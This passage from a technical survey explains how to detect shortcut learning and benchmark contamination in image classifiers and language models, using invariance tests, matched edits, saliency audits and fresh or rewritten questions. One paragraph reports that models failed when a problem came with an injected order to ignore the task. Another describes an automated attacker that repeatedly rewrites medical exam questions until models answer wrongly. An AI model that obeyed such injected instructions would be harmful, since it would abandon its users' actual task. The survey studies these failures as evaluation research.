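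| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Salaudeen and colleagues state in their published abstract that the subsets sometimes make up more than half of the test set. In this table, that is true only of the chest X-rays, where the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over the selected 77%. A group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the selected images (68% compared with 61%). In the wildlife photographs, selected examples included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

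### Could the selection create the pattern?

A method that searches for examples where better models do worse will always find some, even when there is no real effect. Suppose there are 1,000 models and 2,000 examples, and whether a model gets any particular example right is unrelated to its in-distribution accuracy. By chance, about half of the examples will have a slightly negative correlation with that accuracy, typically around −0.03. Each correlation is negligible, but because they are all negative, they add up. If someone selects those 1,000 examples and averages each model's accuracy over them, that average will have a correlation of about −0.62 with in-distribution accuracy, purely because of how the examples were selected.

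Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by selecting the examples with one set of models and measuring the final correlation on another. In the example just given, the correlation on the new models would be about zero. They also drew random subsets, which kept a strong positive correlation, so a smaller test set alone does not reverse the trend. Together, these checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the reversal.

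The separate models share their training data, and many share an architecture or pretraining, so the pattern may not extend to very different models. Testing new models on the same images also doesn't show whether the pattern holds for new patients. To check that, researchers would have to define the group in advance, for example as patients with a particular condition, and then collect new images from patients who fit the definition.

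Wrong labels are a more serious alternative explanation, because they produce an inverse pattern that recurs in every set of models. In a two-class task, a model that is right 60% of the time will match a wrong label 40% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will match it only 10% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that general difficulty, including label noise, is not the explanation, because the most misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. But almost every model fails on those examples, so there is little variation to correlate with anything. The selected subsets could still include mislabelled examples on which the models disagree.

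The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Suppose a better model gains 10 points on 23% of the images and loses 1 point on the other 77%. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, yet accuracy on the larger group has a perfect inverse correlation with overall accuracy. Correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how many points of accuracy are gained or lost. Better models also don't necessarily do worse on every image in a selected 77%, since a minority of those images can pull down the average of an otherwise neutral group.

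OODSelect establishes that an upward trend across a whole test set can hide large groups of examples where the trend is reversed. Determining whether a shortcut causes the reversal in a given group requires a further test, such as editing the suspected cue.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabelled data is often plentiful once a model is deployed, and several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy from it. Garg and colleagues proposed one in 2022 based on the model's confidence. If a model is right on 85% of held-out examples from the training population, their method finds the confidence level that 85% of those examples exceed. If 70% of deployment inputs exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy in deployment is 70%.

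Baek and colleagues (2022) used agreement between models instead. They found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same answer follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new population from its in-distribution accuracy. Because the method relies on accuracy following a line, it has the same limits as accuracy on the line.

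Both methods can miss a shared shortcut. Two networks that follow colour always agree, in training and in deployment, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. If one follows colour and the other shape, they disagree on 32.5% of the training population and 70% of deployment inputs. With only two possible answers, one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their deployment error rates add up to at least 70%. This bound needs no assumption about the shift, but it doesn't show which model is failing.

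No method can tell from the unlabelled inputs alone how often the colour rule will be wrong in deployment. In the deployment population above, the colour bit is wrong 90% of the time and the shape bit 25%. A second population could have these error rates swapped, and its unlabelled data would look the same, because the bits would still disagree 70% of the time and each combination of shape and colour would be as common as in the first.

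A method that assumes covariate shift will give the same estimate for both populations. Averaging the confidence of a model that was well calibrated in training gives the 25.9% error estimate calculated in the previous section, which is almost exactly right for the second population and 64 points too low for the first. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best predictor for the new population. In this example, correct labels for ten randomly chosen deployment inputs would almost always distinguish the two populations.

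## How can one test whether a model relies on a particular cue?

A few correct labels from deployment would expose the colour rule, but an engineer who already suspects colour can test for it earlier. Checking whether colour has a stable relation to the label requires labelled examples from several environments. To find out whether the model uses colour, the engineer needs inputs in which colour has changed or points to the wrong label. A cue is a problem only if the model uses it and its relation to the label is unstable.

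### Comparing environments

An *invariant predictor* is built on features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment considered. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, make this precise. Write $X^e_S$ for the features in some set S, and $Y^e$ for the answer, in environment e. The set is invariant if one function g and one noise distribution F fit every environment:

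$$Y^e=g(X^e_S,\varepsilon^e),\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F,\qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S.$$

The mix of inputs may differ between environments, but the distribution of answers for given values of the features in S may not.

The relation between the answer and its direct causes stays the same across environments, as long as the environments differ only through changes to variables other than the answer. The relation between the answer and its effects often changes. Peters and colleagues use this difference to search for causes in a method called *invariant causal prediction*. It tests every set of features for invariance, discards the sets that fail, and reports the features common to all the remaining sets. If the true set of causes passes, every reported feature must belong to it. The method can therefore report a false cause only when the test wrongly rejects the true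 set, which a 5% test does at most 5% of the time.

One of their examples uses experiments in which biologists switched off genes. One gene's activity varied more in the altered cells than in untouched ones, so the empty set of features failed the test. Given a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

In the two-bit example, the test compares the mean label, for given values of the features, in the two training environments.

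| What is known | Mean label where colour errs 10% of the time | Mean label where colour errs 20% of the time | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Shape is +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Colour is +1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No |
| Shape is −1, colour is +1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | No |

A few hundred examples are enough to see the difference for colour. With 200 from each environment, colour typically matches the label in 180 cases in one and 160 in the other, which gives

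$$z=\frac{0.9-0.8}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}+\dfrac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}}\approx 2.8.$$

A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries if colour were equally reliable in both environments.

However, invariance alone doesn't single out shape. A predictor that uses no features also passes, because the label is balanced in every environment. Invariant causal prediction would therefore report no causes, since the empty set and the set containing shape have no feature in common. Kamath and colleagues likewise find only two invariant predictors when colour's error rate can take any value, one based on shape alone and one that always outputs 0. Someone who wants good predictions would choose the more accurate one.

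The same comparison works on a model's output, which helps when the input is an image and nobody has listed its features. The engineer takes all the rows to which the model gives roughly the same score and compares their average label across environments. In the two-bit example, the ERM predictor outputs about 0.31 when colour is +1 and shape is −1. This equals the average label of those rows in the pooled data, so the model looks well calibrated. But the average is 0.5 in one environment and 0.14 in the other (last row of the table).

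### When the comparison misleads

The environments have to differ in how reliable colour is. Random halves of the pooled data don't work, because colour is equally reliable in both. Peters and colleagues point out that when all environments are identical, every set of features can satisfy their condition (if the variables are jointly normal). Colour would also pass if it happened to be wrong equally often at both training hospitals, however often it was wrong at a third.

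A pass may also result from too little data. With 50 examples per environment instead of 200, a test at the 5% significance level would miss the instability of colour about 70% of the time. But with millions of examples, differences too small to matter become statistically significant. Estimating the size of the difference is more informative. With 200 examples per environment, the estimated gap in colour's accuracy is 10 points with a margin of error of 7, and with 50 the margin is 14.

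A sound feature can fail this test when the classes become more or less common. In the flu example, a cough became stronger evidence of flu because more patients had flu. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nothing acts on the label directly. If the features are effects of the label, as symptoms are of a disease, the engineer can instead compare each feature's distribution within each class across environments. Coughing passes this version of the test, but colour still fails because it matches 90% of positive labels in one environment and 80% in the other.

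An unrecorded variable can have a similar effect, as the missing education data did in the census example. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate a feature before discarding it.

### Examples where the cue is wrong

The easiest way to check whether the model uses an unstable cue is a *conflict-group test*, which scores the model only on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. In the two-bit example, these make up about 15% of the pooled rows. The colour rule gets all of them wrong, while the shape rule gets 75% right, the same as on the other rows. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are also conflict groups.

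A low score on examples where the cue conflicts with the label doesn't prove that the model followed the cue. These examples may be harder, or the label may be wrong and the cue right. A model that relies on the cue should also choose the label the cue suggests more often than it does for similar examples without the cue. If the cue matches the label perfectly in the available data, testers have to create the conflicting examples themselves.

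### Matched edits

A *matched edit* changes the cue in an input and leaves everything else alone. For n inputs $x_j$ with edited copies $x'_j$, the average effect on the probability that the model gives to label y is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y\mid x'_j)-p(y\mid x_j)\big].$$

Flipping the colour bit always changes the colour rule's answer and never changes the shape rule's. This test doesn't need correct labels, because it compares the model's outputs on two nearly identical inputs. The matched photographs of skin lesions with and without surgical ink allow the same comparison, except that the change was made with a pen on the skin.

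*UNMASK* combines both tests in a procedure for text classifiers. It applies the procedure to BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, both trained on MNLI. The MNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each as a small program that returns true or false. The procedure keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

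The next test uses a conflict group. If negation is associated with "contradiction", this group consists of sentence pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions. The test measures whether the classifier answers "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without a negation.

For patterns that pass, a language model rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The small program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning still supports the same label. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than about 3 points and the drop is statistically significant.

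BERT used nine of the ten patterns found in the data and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same for all three training seeds. A pattern's strength in the data poorly predicted whether a model used it. For example, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the test did not show that either model relied on this pattern.

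In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. If the right answer changed in the other six and the classifier's predictions changed with it, those six alone could lower the average probability by up to 6 points, so effects close to the threshold are doubtful. The procedure also removes patterns together when several occur in the same text, which can overstate the effect of each.

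The results on film reviews are harder to interpret. BERT appeared to use none of the 13 word patterns that the researchers could test, although all were strongly associated with positive or negative reviews. The researchers explain that these words are real evidence of sentiment, not shortcuts, but a good classifier should use real evidence, so removing it should change the output. A more likely reason is that the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so other words still expressed it. Such an edit shows whether a model depends on one cue when the rest of the evidence is still there.

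### Reliance on a shortcut or general damage?

A model can also do worse after an edit because the edit removed genuine evidence or made the input harder for any model. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations for detectors of fake speech. In a standard training dataset, real and synthetic recordings differ in how much silence they contain. That difference comes from how particular systems prepare their files, and a new system could easily avoid it.

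They define a detector as having a shortcut if a cue is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation carries that cue even after allowing for the genuine traces of speech synthesis. They checked the first condition by comparing the distributions of silence, loudness and other properties in real and fake recordings. They checked the second by editing recordings and measuring the change in an error score that combines missed fakes and false alarms.

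Two of the detectors had the same design and training recordings, but one trained with added noise only, while the other also trained with trimmed silence, echoes, simulated phone compression and other distortions. The table shows how many times higher the cost was after each edit.

| Edit | Silence kept in training | Silence trimmed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds of silence before fake speech | 65 | 1.5 |
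| Four seconds of silence after fake speech | 45 | 1.4 |
| Frequencies below 2 kHz removed from all recordings | 34 | 9 |
| GSM phone compression (a later dataset) | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Adding silence hurt one detector far more than the other. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut, since silence contains few or no traces of synthesis. Phone compression affected both detectors about equally, which they take as a sign of general damage. Removing low frequencies severely harmed both, probably because it destroyed real evidence. The detectors take in only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the start might also have pushed speech outside that window. Silence at the end is much less likely to do so, but it still had a large effect.

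The ratios exaggerate the difference, though. On unedited recordings, the detector that kept the silence had a cost of 0.004, compared with 0.203 for the other. After the researchers added silence before the fake speech, the costs rose to about 0.26 and 0.30. So the first detector owed its low cost partly to silence, but it was still no worse than the second without it. The comparison also depends on having a detector that doesn't use the cue. If both had relied on silence equally, their performance would have dropped by similar amounts, and the drop would have looked general rather than specific to silence.

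Any edit may also create an input unlike anything in the training data. Four seconds of silence is much longer than the silences in the training recordings, a patch pasted into a photograph leaves hard edges, and deleting a word can leave an odd sentence. The model's output may then change because the input is odd, not because the cue changed. One control is an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the input. Another is to test both adding and removing the cue, which should have opposite effects if the model relies on it.

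Finding no effect can also mislead if the rest of the input contains the same information, as it did with the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network and combined several tests to find out what it had learned.

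In the usual training data, the positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. Any visible difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. A conflict-group test was impossible with this data because neither source contained both positive and negative images.

The researchers first tested the network on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance. They then checked other explanations. Simpler models lost as much, so the network's size did not explain the drop. The definition of a positive case also differed, since some Spanish patients had tested positive without any signs in their lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

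To find out which cues the network used, the researchers made *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that technicians add to show left and right. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also altered the letters and the edges.

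Neither method proves that the classifier depended on the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. To control for the unnaturalness of the edit, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds more than nearly all random patches did.

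These figures describe individual images, so they show that the letters can determine a prediction but not how often they do. The case is strong mainly because the tests have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. The external test revealed a failure but didn't identify its cause. The maps suggested a cause, and the edits confirmed it in particular images.

Some of the network's remaining accuracy in Spain may also come from shortcuts. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly. A network's ability to recognise a patient's sex also doesn't establish that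 the COVID-19 classifier used that information.

### Cues nobody has thought of

All the edits so far require someone to suspect the cue first. One way to find candidate cues is to search the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays in a new dataset, that dataset contains the shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but found neither in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

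G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, screens the attributes recorded with a dataset. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets*, reports that the highest-risk attributes in one image dataset were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of medical records, the doctor's specialty posed a higher risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Few people would have guessed image height, but both kinds of screening still depend on a list of candidate cues, and they show only what a model could exploit.

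Saliency maps and other *post hoc explanations*, which describe what a finished model responds to, seem to avoid the need for a list of suspected cues. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then used matched edits to confirm that a model relied on the cue. When they added the cue to images from other classes, the model had to choose the class linked to that cue more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal models that ignored all three cues.

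When the researchers knew about a visible cue and looked at images that contained it, the maps highlighted the cue. But the maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. The table shows how closely two kinds of map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Images | Gradient map, model uses tag | Gradient map, model ignores tag | Guided backpropagation, model uses tag | Guided backpropagation, model ignores tag |
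|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more clearly when the model ignored it than when the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

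They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. So explanations made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, the median fell to 2 for explanations that test named concepts and stayed at 3 for the other two kinds.

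Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that similarity scores like those in the table are hard to interpret. In one of their examples with simple shapes, maps of random noise scored 0.965, while ideal maps scored 1. They proposed a different measure, based on whether a classifier can tell from explanations alone which models rely on a cue. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't, trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on explanations from models it had not seen.

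The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from saliency maps and 80% to 89% of the time from lists of the training images that had most influenced a prediction, compared with 50% for guessing. So the explanations contained information about the cue that people could not see. But the classifier learned from models whose reliance on that cue was already known, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such models. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a person inspecting the explanations may have no practical way to recognise the information they contain.

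### Recent search methods

Some newer methods compare explanations across models instead of relying on a person to read them. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) test whether an Alzheimer's detector uses a patient's sex by comparing it with a network trained to recognise sex and a reference detector trained on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated. They divide each brain scan into regions and rank the regions by their importance to each network.

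Let u, v and w be the rankings for the audited detector, the sex classifier and the reference. After using linear regression to remove from u and v whatever w can predict, they correlate what is left:

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\big).$$

A high value means that the audited detector and the sex classifier emphasise the same regions more than the disease itself explains. The measure doesn't require anyone to see the cue, which matters because clinicians generally can't tell a patient's sex from a brain scan. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure changed with how strongly the researchers had linked the attribute to the label. However, it is correlational, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons.

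Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculate the correlation for each image and group images with similar patterns. The groups had different error rates, so an auditor can inspect the riskiest groups first. Both the dataset-wide and per-image versions require someone to name the attribute, such as sex, and the training images must be labelled with it.

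Concept methods can search more widely. They represent a concept such as "stripes" as a direction in the network's internal activations and measure how much the output changes along it. To find the direction, researchers usually train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to separate images with the concept from images without it. But a probe can learn shortcuts of its own. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a second probe using, as positive examples, images that a first probe had wrongly labelled as containing a concept. Although its training included no true examples, the second probe recognised the concept with 74% accuracy, averaged over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. A direction labelled "horse" may therefore partly represent the places where people photograph horses.

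Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested tens of thousands of concepts at once, including the 20,000 most common English words, in models that take both images and text. Instead of labelling images by hand, they used a separate model to score how well each word fit each image. They then ranked the words by their influence on the tested model's answer.

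To check the ranking, they trained models on artificial images with one reliable and one spurious feature, then audited them on images where the spurious feature's correlation with the label was reversed. The method found the correct direction of the spurious feature's effect in 92% of cases. A method based only on correlations between concepts and outputs did so in 18%, because it detected the relation in the audit images instead of the one the model had learned.

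The significance test behind the ranking is less convincing. It treats repeated resamples of the same images as separate measurements, so more resampling makes a result look more significant without any new evidence. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and it failed on both pairs of features that concerned position in the image, such as left and right. Saliency maps are better suited to positional features. Janizek and colleagues use the highest-ranked concepts as hypotheses and test them by editing the images.

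## How are memorisation and shortcuts told apart in large language models?

Most of the tests described so far depend on knowing what data the model trained on. Outsiders usually don't know this about large language models, because developers rarely publish the data. The models train on trillions of words, much of it from the web, so a test question that has been online for years may be in the training data along with its answer. The test score may then partly measure performance on training data. It is also unclear what counts as a distribution shift when almost any kind of text could have been in the training data.

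A right answer to a public test question therefore has at least three possible explanations. The model may be able to solve such questions, it may have memorised this one, or it may rely on a shortcut, such as a word that often appears in questions with that answer. Memorising is a form of overfitting, and models memorise test questions because of benchmark contamination, the kind of leakage described earlier. Each explanation implies different results on new questions.

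| Source of the right answer | Old question | New question with the same cue | New question without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Right | Guess | Guess |
| Shortcut | Right | Right | Guess |
| Ability | Right | Right | Right |

Real models mix all three, so researchers have to compare accuracies across many questions.

### Searching for the test in the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to look for copies of the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied a text-matching procedure to 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is probably only six of nine questions, since the sample averaged about nine per subject.

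When the training data is secret, researchers can test for memorisation by hiding part of a question and asking the model to restore it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried this with tasks such as MNLI, the sentence-pair task from the previous section. One model restored the hidden word in 43% to 70% of sentence pairs. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the word often appeared in the other sentence of the pair and the model could copy it. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the question, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and no benchmark had a notably higher rate than the others.

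A model can also guess hidden text correctly for reasons other than memorisation. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three frontier models restored hidden parts of newly generated questions much less often than hidden parts of existing benchmark questions. They still sometimes succeeded on the new questions, and the researchers suspect that patterns in those questions helped.

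A model's training data may also contain the text a question is based on without containing the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo, an open language model, for parts of MNLI and of ANLI, a harder benchmark for the same task. They found the first sentence or passage for about 72% of the questions in ANLI's first round, which uses Wikipedia text, and for 21% of those in MNLI. Only 1% to 4% of the long second sentences in either benchmark appeared in the data, so the full questions were mostly absent.

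### Fresh questions

Even if researchers prove that a model trained on a question, they still don't know how much that raised its score. To measure this, they write new questions that match the old ones and compare the model's scores on both. An early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest showed little difference.

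A model may also score lower on new questions because they are harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test set. One way to control for this is to compare it with a model that has not memorised the old questions. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small language model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 new ones.

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
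| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 |

Before the small model memorised the old questions, it scored 9.5 points higher on them than on the new ones, so only about 16 points of the later gap come from memorisation. Using GPT-4o-mini as the control would raise that estimate to 22.5 points. Training on the old questions also raised accuracy on the new ones from 53% to 74%, which memorised answers cannot explain.

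Researchers who control the training don't have to match leaked and unseen questions for difficulty. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) added 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to a model's training data and kept the other 659 out. If such a split is random, the two halves are equally hard on average, so an accuracy gap of more than about 5 points between them is unlikely to be chance. In another version, the leaked questions were paraphrased but kept their numbers and answers, so a search for identical text would miss them.

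New questions can expose memorised answers but may not expose shortcuts, because questions written to the same instructions as the old ones are likely to include the same cues. Data from another source doesn't always solve this. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared several question-answering datasets that researchers use as out-of-distribution tests. Some were worse at measuring robustness to known shortcuts than an ordinary in-distribution test, partly because they shared those shortcuts with the training data.

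### Rewritten questions

Researchers can change the wording or numbers of old questions instead of writing new ones. The best-known example, GSM-Symbolic (2024), turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 variants of each, with different names and numbers. All 25 models it tested tended to do worse on the variants, which the paper took as a sign that the models were limited in logical reasoning.

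Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of these models and noticed that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. They used a statistical model that separates the effect of number size from the effect of being a variant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a_j+b\,v+c\,\gamma.$$

Here p is the probability of a right answer, and a_j is how easy template j is for the model. The variable v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question. A problem with the numbers 12 and 350 has a γ of about 3.6, and an extra digit in each raises it by about 2. If b is clearly negative, the model does worse on variants even after allowing for number size.

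When the analysis did not account for the size of the numbers, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants. Accounting for it made the difference insignificant for four of those eight. For one of the eight, phi-2, the difference also disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so the difference was probably due to calculation errors. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

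The other 12 models may still have had real drops. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) gave four somewhat newer models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4,473 tests built from the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. But every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its usual level when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore the task. All four also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, often calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. These weaknesses can occur even when a model hasn't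 memorised the problem. For example, a model that obeys an added instruction may have given it priority over the original one.

The largest drops come from tests that keep changing a question until the model fails. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested 16 models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The median score was 86%, and it fell to 80% when the instructions allowed for more than one right option. For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions it had answered correctly and let an automated attacker alter them for up to five rounds. The attacker had access to the model's earlier replies and could invert the question, add answer options or insert a distracting story. The median model eventually got 94% of the questions wrong.

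Pan and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores may reflect superficial memorisation, but this experiment is weak evidence. Failures accumulate over repeated attacks, so a model with a 43% chance of failing in each of five independent rounds would also fail at least once on 94% of questions. Some of the changes also make a question harder even for someone who understands the material. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical cases on which the best model had scored only 42%, similar attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. Misleading input therefore seems to cause failures even when a model has no high score that memorisation could explain. Several of the models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were also generations old when the paper appeared in July 2026, so its failure rates may not apply to current ones.

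A drop in accuracy on rewritten questions can mean that the new version is harder, that the model had memorised the original, or that the change removed a shortcut. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* replaced direct wording with indirect references in 100 MMLU questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 7 points. Indirect references may be harder to understand, so this drop is ambiguous in the same way.

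The key control for memorisation is to rewrite fresh questions in the same way as old ones. Accuracy should fall by about the same amount on both if the rewriting only makes questions harder, but it should fall more on the old questions if the models had memorised them. To test for a shortcut, researchers can then compare accuracy on fresh questions with and without the suspected cue.

### Removing what the answer depends on

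Another approach is to remove information that a person would need. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy.

Such percentages are hard to interpret without allowing for guessing. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with images and 56% without, on questions with four options. It keeps 70% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would give 25%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use a measure that subtracts the chance level c from both scores s:

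$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{reduced}}-c}{s_{\text{full}}-c}.$$

In this example R is 56%. Benchmarks also differ in how far above chance models score without images. *NeuroQA* (2026) reports that accuracy without images was 24 points above chance on one set of questions from medical textbooks and 27 points above on a set of 3D scans. On NeuroQA's own benchmark of brain scans, it was only 5 points above chance after the answers were balanced and question templates that gave them away were removed.

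The two conditions must also use the same questions. In the Japanese medical exams in *JMed48k* (2026), the questions with images differ in content from those without, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the image. The researchers instead removed the images from the questions that had them and counted how often each answer changed. If $p_{10}$ is the share of questions that a model gets right only with the image, and $p_{01}$ the share it gets right only without it, the net benefit of the image is $p_{10}-p_{01}$. Most of the correct answers from models specialised in medicine were to questions they got right with or without the image. When the answer options were in the image, those models did no better than guessing.

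Some questions about an image can be answered without seeing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored higher across all questions than two models that also saw the X-rays. But on the questions that needed the image, every system that used it beat the text-only model.

Removing information doesn't by itself separate memorisation from shortcuts, because a right answer without the image could come from a memorised question, a cue in the wording or ordinary medical knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis separated them by combining removal with fresh questions. They tested eight large language models and some older ones on MNLI and ANLI after deleting every noun. People find many of these noun-free sentence pairs impossible to judge, yet the models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance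 accuracy on MNLI, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI has fewer cues because people were asked to write sentences for it that would fool strong models.

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation was a plausible explanation. If the models had memorised it, the deletion should reduce accuracy less on questions whose text appears in the training data. The researchers made 80 such comparisons across the four open models. Only seven showed a clear difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and those seven were not all in the same direction.

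They then created new sentence pairs, starting from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For 168 pairs, the second sentence followed MNLI's style, in which words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction. For another 148, the second sentence was written under instructions to avoid such cues. The table shows the percentage of above-chance accuracy that four of the models kept.

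| Model | Nouns deleted, MNLI style | Nouns deleted, no cues | Only nouns and verbs left, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs left, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |

When nouns were deleted, leaving words like "not" in place, all eight models did better on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed cue words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the pairs were new. If the MNLI-style pairs had just been easier, the models should have done better on them after both kinds of deletion.

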